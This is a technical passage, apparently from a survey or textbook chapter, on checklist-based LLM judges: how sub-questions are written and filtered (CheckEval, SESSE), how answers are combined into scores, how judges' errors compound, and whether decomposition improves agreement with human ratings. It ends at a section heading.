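To score a summary, the judge gets the article, the summary, a definition of the dimension and a batch of questions, and answers each question "yes" or "no". The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

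The expansion raises the average correlation with human ratings only from 0.46 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.53 to 0.55 on Topical-Chat, so the 15 SummEval questions that people wrote do nearly as well as the full 113. The filter matters even less, and it removed only 10 of 228 questions across the two datasets. Three human checkers thought it should have removed one or two more per dimension, mostly because those questions overlapped with others, but removing them hardly changed the correlations.

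Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval with G-Eval's ratings using 12 judges, all released by the end of 2024. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings, averaged over four dimensions of each dataset.

| Judge | SummEval, G-Eval | SummEval, CheckEval | Topical-Chat, G-Eval | Topical-Chat, CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
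| Mistral-Small (22B) | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-Large (123B) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
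| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

CheckEval does better in 22 of 24 comparisons, but most of the average gain comes from models that were bad at giving ratings. For Mistral-Large, the best judge with either method, the gain is 0.03 on one dataset and 0.01 on the other. The comparison also favours CheckEval somewhat, because Lee and colleagues took a single rating from G-Eval and left out its probability weighting. Averaging three sampled ratings made no difference on Topical-Chat, but they tried this only with Mistral-Large, for which the two methods already scored almost the same.

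A second baseline, SEEval, has the model briefly explain its rating, and averages 0.41 and 0.48. Its Topical-Chat results for Mistral-Small and Llama-3.1-8B are identical to four decimal places on every dimension, so one row is probably a copying error.

The results also differ by dimension, which the averages don't show. On coherence in SummEval, CheckEval beat G-Eval for all 12 judges. On relevance, it did worse for nine of them, including GPT-4 Turbo, which fell from 0.51 to 0.42. The questions may partly explain this. One seed question is whether the summary covers all the critical points, but it can't list those points because every article gets the same checklist. Another is whether the summary uses the same terminology as the source, which SummEval's definition of relevance doesn't require.

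Zhou and Tan later ran their own version of CheckEval on 100 SummEval summaries with GPT-5 as the judge. The correlation for fluency was 0.82, while no judge in the original study exceeded 0.49. A stronger model probably explains some of the difference, but the choice of summaries could matter just as much.

### Agreement between judges

Lee and colleagues put more weight on how much CheckEval improves agreement between judges, which they measured with Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa. Across all 12 judges, alpha rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 with CheckEval on SummEval, and from 0.06 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat. Kappa rose less, from 0.19 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.34 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat. The abstract gives an average improvement of 0.45, which seems to come from averaging over groups of similar models. Agreement on SummEval was much higher among the three largest open models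 (0.67) than among the three smallest (0.24).

Some of this gain may arise because G-Eval's judges have to agree on a number from 1 to 5, whereas the CheckEval figures appear to measure agreement on individual yes/no answers. The number of options isn't the whole explanation, since kappa rose only from 0.19 to 0.28 when Lee and colleagues reduced G-Eval's SummEval ratings to "high" or "low". Many checklist questions are also easier than deciding whether a summary is good, so judges should agree more often about the spelling of proper nouns, for example, than about fluency.

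Agreement between judges is useful to someone who wants to replace one judge with another, but it's weak evidence that the judges are right. On relevance, agreement among the 12 judges was 0.76, their highest on any SummEval dimension, and agreement among the three largest open models was 0.88. Three people who answered the same questions about 100 summaries reached only 0.53. Yet relevance is the dimension on which CheckEval usually tracked human ratings less well than G-Eval did. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern. After a model split and clarified the criteria without seeing any human labels, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with people.

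A smaller experiment suggests that the questions account for part of the remaining gap with human ratings. Three people applied the full checklist to 20 SummEval summaries, and their scores correlated at 0.69 with the original ratings. Scores from the three largest open models correlated at 0.72 to 0.73 with these human checklist scores. So even when people answer the questions, their scores differ noticeably from the ratings people give directly. Twenty summaries are too few to say by how much, and Lee and colleagues chose them to cover a wide range of quality, which tends to raise correlations.

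### SESSE: questions from the judge's mistakes

Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, use a judge's past errors to decide what to ask. Their judge picks the better of two responses, A or B. The name stands for "Sketch, Expand, Sort, Summarize, Evaluate", and a preparatory stage comes first:

0. The judge compares pairs holistically, and the program collects those where its choice differs from the human label.
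1. *Sketch*: the judge turns these errors into conditional questions. Each has the form "If this condition applies, which response better satisfies this property: A, B or NA?", where NA means "not applicable".
2. *Expand*: the program groups the questions into 25 clusters by similarity of meaning.
3. *Sort*: within each cluster, it ranks the questions so that the top few differ as much as possible, and keeps up to ten.
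4. *Summarize*: a model writes one general condition for each cluster and merges clusters that are nearly the same.
5. *Evaluate*: for a new pair, the judge selects the clusters whose conditions apply and answers their questions. The response with more votes wins.

Stages 0 to 4 run once, and the resulting question bank then serves every new pair. SESSE isn't in AutoChecklist, but it comes closest to the inductive type because it works upwards from observations. It also has some of the advantages of a per-item checklist, since the judge skips clusters that don't apply. (The paper groups CheckEval with methods that derive their criteria from model answers, which is a mistake, as CheckEval starts from definitions.)

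Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef used 1,985 RewardBench pairs to build the bank and the other 1,000 to test it. They compared SESSE with the same judge reasoning in free text before choosing.

| Judge | Holistic, reasoning first | SESSE | Pairs SESSE left tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

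SESSE was less accurate with all three judges, though the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash wasn't statistically significant. Both accuracy columns leave out SESSE's ties, which favors SESSE because the holistic judge gets about two-thirds of those pairs right. If we break the ties by coin flip and count every pair, the gap grows from 1.2 to 1.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3.5 to about 6 for Qwen2-VL-7B.

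SESSE also needs many more model calls than the holistic judge. With ten questions per cluster, it makes roughly 282 calls per pair instead of one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well with two questions per cluster as with ten, but that still takes dozens of calls.

In return, the user gets a record of votes on specific criteria and better results on some kinds of prompt. On prompts that a model should refuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 75.9% to 91.5%. But it lost a good deal of accuracy on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because the judge selected safety questions that didn't apply.

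SESSE is "training-free" in that the judge's parameters never change, but its question bank is fitted to human preferences. Stage 0 needs pairs with human labels, and the researchers also chose the number of questions per cluster by accuracy on those pairs. TICK and CheckEval need no such labels.

### Good questions and common faults

A good sub-question asks one thing, can be answered from the text and any source supplied with it, and is about something the task requires. Dash and colleagues list four ways a checklist can go wrong, and the bridge summary can illustrate them.

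| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Too coarse | "Does the summary include the closing and reopening dates?" | The answer is "no", though one date is there |
| Too fine | "Does the summary include the day of closing?" and "Does it include the month?" | One date counts twice |
| Invented requirement | "Does the summary include the cost of the work?" | The summary gains a point for something commuters don't need |
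| Missing requirement | No question about the reopening date | The summary loses nothing by omitting it |

A simple test for coarseness, part of a five-point check in *DecomposeRL* (2026), is to reject questions that join separate things with "and" or "or". This would reject CheckEval's seed question about whether a summary is "free from formatting issues and correctly capitalized", but not "Are all sentences grammatically correct?", which covers every sentence at once. A prompt in *From Structure to Validity* (2026) has a better criterion, that a question should contain exactly one requirement that can fail independently. For example, closing and reopening dates can fail separately, so they need separate questions, but the day and month of a single date rarely fail separately, so one question can cover both.

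Models sometimes write questions that nobody could answer from the text. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) compared model-written checklists with ones that experts had helped to write. For a legal summary, GPT-4o included an item on whether a legal expert or peer had reviewed it. The lists were similar in length (20 items against the experts' 26 for the legal task, and 7 against 6 for a chemistry task), but the model's chemistry list lacked the experts' items on the conjugate acid and base.

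Estimates of how common these faults are vary greatly, partly because researchers look for different ones. For *OctoBench* (2026), which tests whether coding assistants follow written instructions, human auditors found that over 95% of checklist items were clear, grounded in evidence and free of conflicts or duplicates. Most of the rest were ambiguous or combined several requirements. However, auditing existing items can't reveal missing ones.

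*RubricBench* (2026) compares model-written criteria with human ones and reports much worse results. The models' lists had "hallucination rates" above 70% and missed nearly half of the critical requirements, even when they averaged more than 13 items. CheckEval's lists covered the largest share of the human criteria, 53.8%, probably because people supply its starting points. In one example, the user's request was impossible, and the human criteria required the response to say so. The model-written list instead included items such as specific software libraries, so the judge rejected a correct refusal and accepted a made-up solution. The 70% figure may overstate the problem, since an item that people left out isn't necessarily wrong, but the missing requirements are a clearer failure.

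Models do much better when the requirements are already written down than when they have to work out what a user needs but hasn't said. Splitting up stated requirements seems to be easy. In *FineVerify* (2026), people checked how two models split compound search questions into parts, and judged 30 of 30 splits faithful for GPT-5-mini and 29 of 30 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Some faults only show up when a judge applies the questions. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 12,920 questions for 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, then tried them on responses from 16 models. They removed 34.9% of the questions, a far larger share than CheckEval's filter, which checks only the text of the questions. They dropped questions that every model passed or every model failed, questions that the two best models failed while the worst passed, and questions whose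 answers changed when they repeated the same run. Some of these rules risk removing useful questions. A seventeenth model might fail a question that all 16 passed, and a question that the best models fail may reflect a real weakness in them.

Better questions can make a large difference. Dash and colleagues trained a small model with checklist scores as the reward and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check exactly. With GPT-OSS-20B answering the questions, the small model improved only from 73.9% to 75.1% when it had written the questions itself, but it reached 82.4% with questions from DeepSeek-R1 and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B answering, the three figures were 81.0%, 84.0% and 86.6%, so a stronger judge partly made up for weaker questions. Good questions are not enough, however, if the judge can't answer them.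 When Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef gave Qwen2-VL-7B a question bank written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, its best accuracy stayed at 66.3%.

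## Combining the answers into one score

A judge can answer every sub-question correctly and still produce a misleading score, because the aggregation rule determines how much each answer counts. The effect of this choice ranges from small to very large, depending on how the score is used.

### Eight answers, seven results

Suppose a model rewrites the bridge summary for commuters as "The Harbour Bridge will close for repairs on 3 March. Buses will use the tunnel instead." The summary still omits the reopening date, which the user asked for. A judge answers eight questions about the summary, all correctly. Both sets of weights below are invented.

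| Question | Answer | Weight proposed by a model | Weight learned from human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give the closing date? | Yes | 20% | 15% |
| Does it give the reopening date? | No | 30% | 40% |
| Does it say where the buses will go? | Yes | 15% | 15% |
| Does it name the bridge? | Yes | 10% | 5% |
| Does the article support every statement? | Yes | 10% | 20% |
| Does it leave out what commuters don't need? | Yes | 5% | 0% |
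| Does it have at most two sentences? | Yes | 5% | 0% |
| Is it grammatical? | Yes | 5% | 5% |

The same answers give very different results under different rules.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Needs human ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | 7/8 | 0.88 | No |
| Weighted sum, model's weights | 1 − 0.30 | 0.70 | No |
| Weighted sum, learned weights | 1 − 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Model's weights, capped at 0.50 if an essential item is missing | Lower of 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
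| All must pass | One "no" | Fail | No |
| At most one "no" | One "no" | Pass | Only if ratings decide how many to allow |
| The model combines the answers | No fixed formula | Could be anything | No |

A judge that combines its answers using learned weights is a trained metric, even if its language model is unchanged. The other rules add no training, unless someone picks the rule, the cap or the number of permitted "no" answers by checking which best matches human ratings.

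The capped rule comes from *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding assistants. Its graders add up weighted scores for the criteria, limit the total if a must-pass criterion fails, and give zero if a stricter "gate" fails. Without the cap, a program that lacks an essential property could still get most of the points.

### Choosing the weights

TICK and CheckEval use the share of "yes" answers as the score, which gives a topic more weight when the checklist has more questions about it. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of France. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than the correct answer, Paris, because the checklist has two questions about style and only one about fact.

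Criteria with equal weights can also affect the total score unequally if the judge's probabilities replace its "yes" and "no" answers. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad texts by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another. The criterion with the wider margin then affects the total more.

One remedy is to ask the model for weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DnA-Eval*, have a model compare two responses in four steps. It takes the aspects to evaluate from the task, or proposes three if the task has none. It scores both responses on each aspect, in separate prompts so that one score doesn't influence the next. It then proposes percentage weights from the user's question alone, without seeing the responses. Finally, ordinary software computes

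score = Σ *w*ⱼ *S*ⱼ

where *S*ⱼ is a response's score on aspect *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight, and the response with the higher total wins.

Across four models and four collections of human preferences, this did better than asking for overall scores directly in 13 of 16 comparisons, equally well in two and worse in one, when pairs that people called ties are included. The abstract's "up to 39.6%" is a relative gain for GPT-4 on one small collection, where agreement rose from 42.4% to 59.1% with ties excluded. With ties included, it rose from 46.3% to 51.3%.

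These comparisons don't show whether the weights helped, since DnA-Eval also split the evaluation into aspects. Crowd workers' rankings of the aspects were usually closer to each other than to the rankings from model-proposed weights.

Yang, Pan and colleagues changed only the weights, keeping the criteria and the judge's answers the same, and measured how often the response people preferred got the higher score. The table shows averages across their six benchmarks.

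| Weights | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0% |
| A model assigns them all at once | 73.2% |
| Lower for criteria that overlap | 74.7% |
| A model compares criteria two at a time | 75.7% |

The researchers developed the last method themselves. For every pair of criteria, a model judges which matters more, once in each order, and the program computes the weights that best fit these comparisons. Eight criteria need 56 calls, but all responses to the same prompt can use the same weights. The researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate its results.

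The third row uses a scheme from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) that needs no human labels. The scheme did less well in *From Structure to Validity*, where it lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 with another. Adding up the scores through a hierarchy instead of a flat list changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Weights therefore improve accuracy in choosing the better of two responses by perhaps two or three points at most.

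Expert weights aren't a reliable standard either. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-person panel's view of which criteria were necessary. The average correlation was only about 0.2. In 10 of 48 rubrics it was negative, meaning that criteria the panel considered less necessary tended to carry more weight.

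### Learning the weights from human ratings

In *HD-Eval*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) use human ratings to set the weights. GPT-4 splits the task into criteria and scores each text on every criterion from 0 to 5. The researchers then fit a small statistical model, such as a linear regression, to predict the human ratings from these scores. *HD-Eval* finds the criteria that contribute most to the prediction, has GPT-4 split those further, and repeats the process until the hierarchy has three levels.

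The researchers trained on up to half of the ratings in each dataset and tested on the other half. The table gives Spearman correlations for training on half, averaged across dimensions for datasets that have several. SFHOT is a dataset of sentences that programs generated from structured data about hotels.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | SFHOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, holistic | 0.513 | 0.590 | 0.364 |
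| HD-Eval's criteria, plain average | 0.530 | 0.615 | 0.313 |
| HD-Eval's criteria, linear regression | 0.534 | 0.617 | 0.443 |
| HD-Eval's criteria, small neural network | 0.535 | 0.638 | 0.432 |

On SummEval, the gain over the holistic judge is small, and the plain average achieves most of it. On SFHOT, the plain average does worse than the holistic judge, and learning the weights makes a large difference. Even the plain average involves some training, because the method had already used human ratings to choose which criteria to split.

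Learned weights also need enough ratings. With a quarter of the Topical-Chat data instead of half, the linear regression's correlation fell to 0.519, well below that of GPT-4 without any training. The neural network still reached 0.621.

### Giving the answers back to the model

Li and colleagues also tested having the model do the combining, as DecompEval does. They gave each model its aspect scores and asked it for an overall score instead of calculating the weighted sum. The weighted sum did better in 14 of 16 comparisons, and they concluded that language models are poor at this arithmetic.

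The size of the gap suggests the conclusion is out of date. The calculator's average advantage was 4 to 8 points for GPT-3.5, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, but only about 1 point for GPT-4, and all four models date from 2023. A stronger reason to use a calculator today is that anyone can check the calculation and see how much each answer changed the score.

Some judges skip the sub-answers. With one prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model receives a list of criteria and instructions to consider them "holistically" and return a single rating from 1 to 10. This takes one call but leaves no record of which criteria the response failed.

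### How errors add up

The number of questions affects a pass/fail verdict and an average in opposite ways. Under an all-must-pass rule, every extra question is another chance to fail a good text by mistake. Suppose each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good texts, and the errors are independent. A good text passes with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the checklist rejects two good texts in five, although each check is right about 95% of them. With 35 checks, the number in CheckEval's fluency list, only 17% of good texts would pass. To pass 90% of good texts with ten checks, each check could wrongly fail only about 1%.

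Allowing one "no" in ten answers raises the probability that a good text passes from 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 to 0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.91. However, any bad text with only one "no" also passes.

If the errors aren't independent, more good texts pass. In the extreme case where all ten checks fail the same 5% of texts, 95% pass. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, found that multiplying the separate pass rates predicted the real pass rate to within 2 points for 12 versions of a checklist. This supports independence less than it appears to, because they multiplied within groups of three correct reports. A check that fails all three or none gives the right product whether or not errors are independent.

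Averaging has the opposite property, since extra questions help most when their errors are independent. Treat each answer as a noisy measurement of the same quality, with error variance σ², and let the errors of any two answers correlate at *r*. The variance of the sum of *k* errors consists of *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

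σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

The table shows the fraction of the original variance that remains.

| Number of answers | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If the judge's errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 30 questions instead of 10 removes very little additional error. A judge that misreads the article, or leans towards "yes" on a particular text, will make related mistakes on many questions, and averaging can't remove the error they share.

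It's hard to measure *r* for a real checklist. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a single estimated quality for each response explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between answers to different criteria. But good responses should satisfy many criteria at once, so dependent answers don't imply dependent errors. The quality estimate also comes from the answers themselves, so it may include any general bias the judge has towards a response.

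Better measurements exist for several judges answering the same question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average. By the formula above, 46% of the variance remains, so nine votes carry about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

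Using different judges for the checklist may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that one type of judge made with high confidence and collected verdicts on the same items from three language models. Of the 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected.

### What makes a checklist strict

Asgari and colleagues tested all-must-pass checklists on a task where they knew the right verdicts. In the task, an AI agent inspects an invented company's cloud systems and reports the security weaknesses. They built 12 such systems, planted two weaknesses in each, and prepared two correct reports and four flawed ones per system. Each flawed report had one fault, such as omitting a weakness or exaggerating one. The judge saw the report, the checklist and the true state of the system.

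When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same reports under different rubrics, the share of correct reports that passed ranged from 2% to 100%.

| Rubric | Correct reports passed |
|---|---|
| No checks, only a request for a verdict | 100% |
| 6 checks written by a researcher | 95.8% |
| 4 checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.8% |
| 8 checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1% |
| 12 checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% |

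Nearly all the model-written checks that failed correct reports required something the task didn't. For example, one check was whether the report recommends disabling anonymous access, but the task was only to report weaknesses. If the score were the share of "yes" answers, such a check would lower a good report's score by one point out of twelve, but when every check must pass, the report fails. The 100% in the first row isn't a good result either, because without checks Sonnet also passed every report that had left out a planted weakness.

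Changing the judge made little difference. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 all passed at least 95.8% of correct reports with the researcher's checks and at most 4.2% with the twelve model-written checks. Their results differed widely only when the rubric was a general 1-to-5 scale and a report needed a 5 to pass, in which case Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports and Opus passed 79.2%. All three judges come from one company, so the choice of judge may matter more among more varied models.

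The rule for combining answers greatly affected how many correct reports passed. On an enlarged set of 108 reports, 2 of 36 correct reports (5.6%) passed another model-written checklist when every answer had to be "yes". With the same answers and one "no" allowed, 25 passed (69.4%).

The relaxed rule would have let more flawed reports pass on an improved checklist from the same study. Opus had revised this checklist after seeing 36 reports with the correct verdicts. The revised checklist caught all 72 flawed reports, but 24 of them failed only one check. Allowing one "no" would have passed those 24 and lowered the catch rate to 67%.

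The researchers repeated the experiment on two datasets with human labels. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, each labelled as consistent or inconsistent with its source. RAGTruth contains answers and summaries that models wrote from supplied passages, with any unsupported content marked by people. In the table, "passed" refers to good texts and "caught" to bad ones.

| Rubric | SummEdits, passed | SummEdits, caught | RAGTruth, passed | RAGTruth, caught |
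|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 general checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 general checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 general checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On RAGTruth, ten checks catch 7 percentage points more of the bad responses than a free verdict does, but they reject about half of the good responses that the free verdict accepts. One check, which forbids conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, failed just over half of the faithful answers to questions. Another forbids merging separate passages. Answering a question from several passages usually requires some of this inference and merging, and the human annotators had allowed both.

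When the judge received the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses, presumably because one borderline inference no longer decided the outcome. On the security reports, the same change made no difference to the twelve model-written checks, perhaps because a missing recommendation is a clear failure under any reading of the rule.

### Which check is responsible?

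To repair a strict checklist, we need to know which checks catch bad texts and which reject good ones. Counting each check's "no" answers is misleading, because a text often fails several checks at once. Asgari and colleagues use the *Shapley value* to divide responsibility among the checks. This is a method from game theory that splits a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the checks, and the judge's answers stay fixed.

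Take a text on which *n* checks got a "no", and build the checklist one check at a time:

1. An empty checklist passes the text.
2. Add the checks in a random order. The verdict changes from pass to fail exactly once, when the first check with a "no" arrives.
3. That check gets the full credit for this order, and all other checks get none.
4. Each of the *n* checks is equally likely to be the first of them to arrive. Averaged over all orders, each therefore gets 1/*n*, and a check with a "yes" gets 0.

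Computing a Shapley value generally means considering every subset of the players, and ten checks have 1,024 subsets. But under all-must-pass, the program only has to count the "no" answers for each text. It then adds up each check's shares, as *credit* on flawed texts and *blame* on correct ones. The paper gives an example with four checks.

| Text | Human label | Checks with "no" | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
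| 1 | Flawed | A | A gets 1 credit |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | A and B get 1/2 credit each |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D get 1/3 credit each |
| 4 | Correct | D | D gets 1 blame |
| 5 | Correct | None | None |

Check A has 1.5 credits, B has 0.83, and C and D have 0.33 each. The total is 3, the number of flawed texts caught. Deleting D would let the correct text 4 pass, and every flawed text would still be caught because B and C also catch text 3. Deleting A would let the flawed text 1 pass. Deleting only B or only C would let no flawed text pass, but deleting B, C and D would let text 3 pass, so the credits need recalculating after every deletion.

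This method clearly separated good checks from bad ones on the 108 security reports. The improved checklist still rejected six correct reports, and all the blame went to 72 checks inherited from the earlier draft. The 23 checks that Opus added after seeing the correct verdicts received 25.5 credits and no blame.

The method needs only one pass/fail label per text, but anyone who uses it to select checks is fitting the checklist to those labels. It also undervalues checks for rare faults. If no labelled text has the fault, the check gets no credit, however important it is. (The same researchers found that letting a model review its own checklist, without labels, often deleted checks that caught faults no other check did.)

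Another assumption is that removing one check doesn't change the answers to the others. In this study, putting a check in a longer or shorter list changed 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers, about as many as rerunning the same list did. DecompEval would probably violate the assumption, because each answer becomes part of the next prompt. A judge that uses the share of "yes" answers as its score doesn't need Shapley values, since every "no" lowers the score by the same amount.

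### Why accuracy can hide the problem

Researchers often build test sets for judges by planting faults in good texts, so most of the texts are flawed. On such a set, a checklist that rejects nearly everything looks accurate. If a fraction *p* of the texts is flawed,

accuracy = (1 − *p*) × share of correct texts passed + *p* × share of flawed texts caught.

The table applies this to two of the security checklists, using their results on the 108 reports.

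| Checklist | Correct passed | Flawed caught | Accuracy, 50% flawed | Accuracy, 90% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a researcher | 97.2% | 83.3% | 90% | 85% |
| Written by a model | 5.6% | 98.6% | 52% | 89% |
| Reject everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 90% |

On the set where 90% of the texts are flawed, the model-written checklist beats the researcher's, and rejecting every text beats both. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two rates separately, or their average, which doesn't depend on the proportion of flawed texts.

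### Limits on what a score can overrule

In a sum, a high score on one question can make up for a low score on another. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, argue that this defeats the purpose of splitting the evaluation. They scored steps of a model's reasoning on seven aspects, including logical validity and factual support, and used a weighted sum of the scores as the reward for training. If logical validity or factual support scored below 0.5, the lower of those two scores replaced the sum. Training with this reward worked no better than standard training. Removing any one aspect changed the result by at most one question in 100.

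They then tried a different way to choose among several answers to a question, with no further training. For questions about documents, the program keeps the most common answer if it appears in the retrieved text. If it doesn't, the judge's preferred answer can replace it, provided that answer appears in the text word for word. If neither appears, the program can use a newly derived "repair" that does. Supported answers always rank above unsupported ones, and scores can only change the order within each group.

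| Method of choosing | GSM8K (500 maths questions) | HotpotQA (300 questions about documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% |
| Judge's favourite | 56.8% | 15.7% |
| Evidence first, then judge | 58.2% | 17.3% |

In a separate test on 30 HotpotQA questions, the answer the judge picked was right 10.0% of the time, the most common answer 20.0%, and the answer picked by the evidence rule 26.7%.

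Zhang and colleagues conclude that decomposition fails when its results are added up and helps when they divide the candidates into groups. The experiments don't isolate that difference, because the sum was a training reward, while the grouping chose among finished answers. The grouping also depends on one check of the evidence, not on the seven aspects. For maths questions, the rule uses an answer that a second model derived and checked, so some of the gain may come from that model's ability to solve the problem. The advantage over the judge's favourite was also too small to be statistically reliable on either dataset. A direct test would keep the candidates and sub-answers fixed and compare adding up the sub-answers with using one or two of them as gates.

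## Whether decomposition makes scores more accurate

The evidence so far is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that CheckEval's checklists usually tracked human ratings better than a single rating from the same judge, but SESSE picked the better of two responses less often than a judge that simply reasoned before choosing. Such results are hard to interpret because a decomposed judge differs from a holistic one in several ways. It usually works from more detailed criteria, writes more before scoring, and scores on a finer scale. Sometimes its designers also used human ratings to build it. Any of these differences could improve the scores even if decomposition had no effect.

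The question is older than LLM judges. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (2022) examines smaller models that check a summary by testing whether the article implies it. It compared several ways of splitting the texts, from whole documents down to parts of sentences, and found that finer splitting isn't always better.

### DecompEval's results

Ke and colleagues (2023) found that DecompEval correlated more strongly with human ratings than any other untrained metric they tested, on all eight dimensions in their main results. The table gives Spearman correlations.

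| Dataset | Dimension | Best other untrained metric | DecompEval | UniEval (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Coherence | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.575 |
| SummEval | Consistency | 0.311 | 0.455 | 0.446 |
| SummEval | Fluency | 0.248 | 0.285 | 0.449 |
| SummEval | Relevance | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.426 |
| Topical-Chat | Naturalness | 0.266 | 0.435 | 0.514 |
| Topical-Chat | Coherence | 0.313 | 0.435 | 0.613 |
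| Topical-Chat | Engagingness | 0.439 | 0.467 | 0.605 |
| Topical-Chat | Groundedness | 0.391 | 0.659 | about 0.58 |

DecompEval also beat UniEval on consistency and groundedness, the two dimensions that depend most on comparing a text with supplied material. UniEval led by at least 0.07 on the other six.

These results are weak evidence on whether splitting improves accuracy. The other untrained metrics were word-overlap measures and metrics built on older models without instruction tuning, so DecompEval's lead could come entirely from its model. G-Eval, which appeared four months earlier and doesn't use splitting, averaged 0.514 on SummEval with GPT-4, while DecompEval averaged 0.359 with a far smaller model.

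Ke and colleagues tested the effect of the sub-questions directly by removing them and their answers from the prompt and asking only the final question. They also tried two smaller models and other changes to the prompt, all on Topical-Chat.

| Version | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 3 billion parameters | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.467 | 0.659 | 0.499 |
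| No sub-questions or sub-answers | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.433 | 0.643 | 0.472 |
| No opening instruction | 0.427 | 0.418 | 0.442 | 0.651 | 0.485 |
| Final question moved before the text | 0.431 | 0.402 | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.474 |
| Full method, 780 million parameters | 0.217 | 0.165 | 0.390 | 0.525 | 0.324 |
| Full method, 250 million parameters | 0.175 | 0.206 | 0.386 | 0.291 | 0.265 |

Without the sub-answers, the correlations fell by 0.016 to 0.036. They fell on all four dimensions, which is some evidence that the effect is real, but it's small. Moving the final question earlier in the prompt lowered the correlations almost as much on average, and considerably more on groundedness.

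The test also can't separate the effect of splitting a text from the effect of asking about it twice. Replies in Topical-Chat average about 23 words, so many can only have one or two sentences. A one-sentence reply can't be split, so the sub-question covers the same text as the final question. SummEval's summaries are nearly three times as long and would have been a better test.

Increasing the model's size from 250 million to 3 billion parameters raised the mean by 0.23, more than eight times the effect of the sub-answers. Engagingness gained the least. Its score is a sum over sentences, which favours long replies whichever model is used, and this may be why even the smallest model reached 0.386.

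### BinEval

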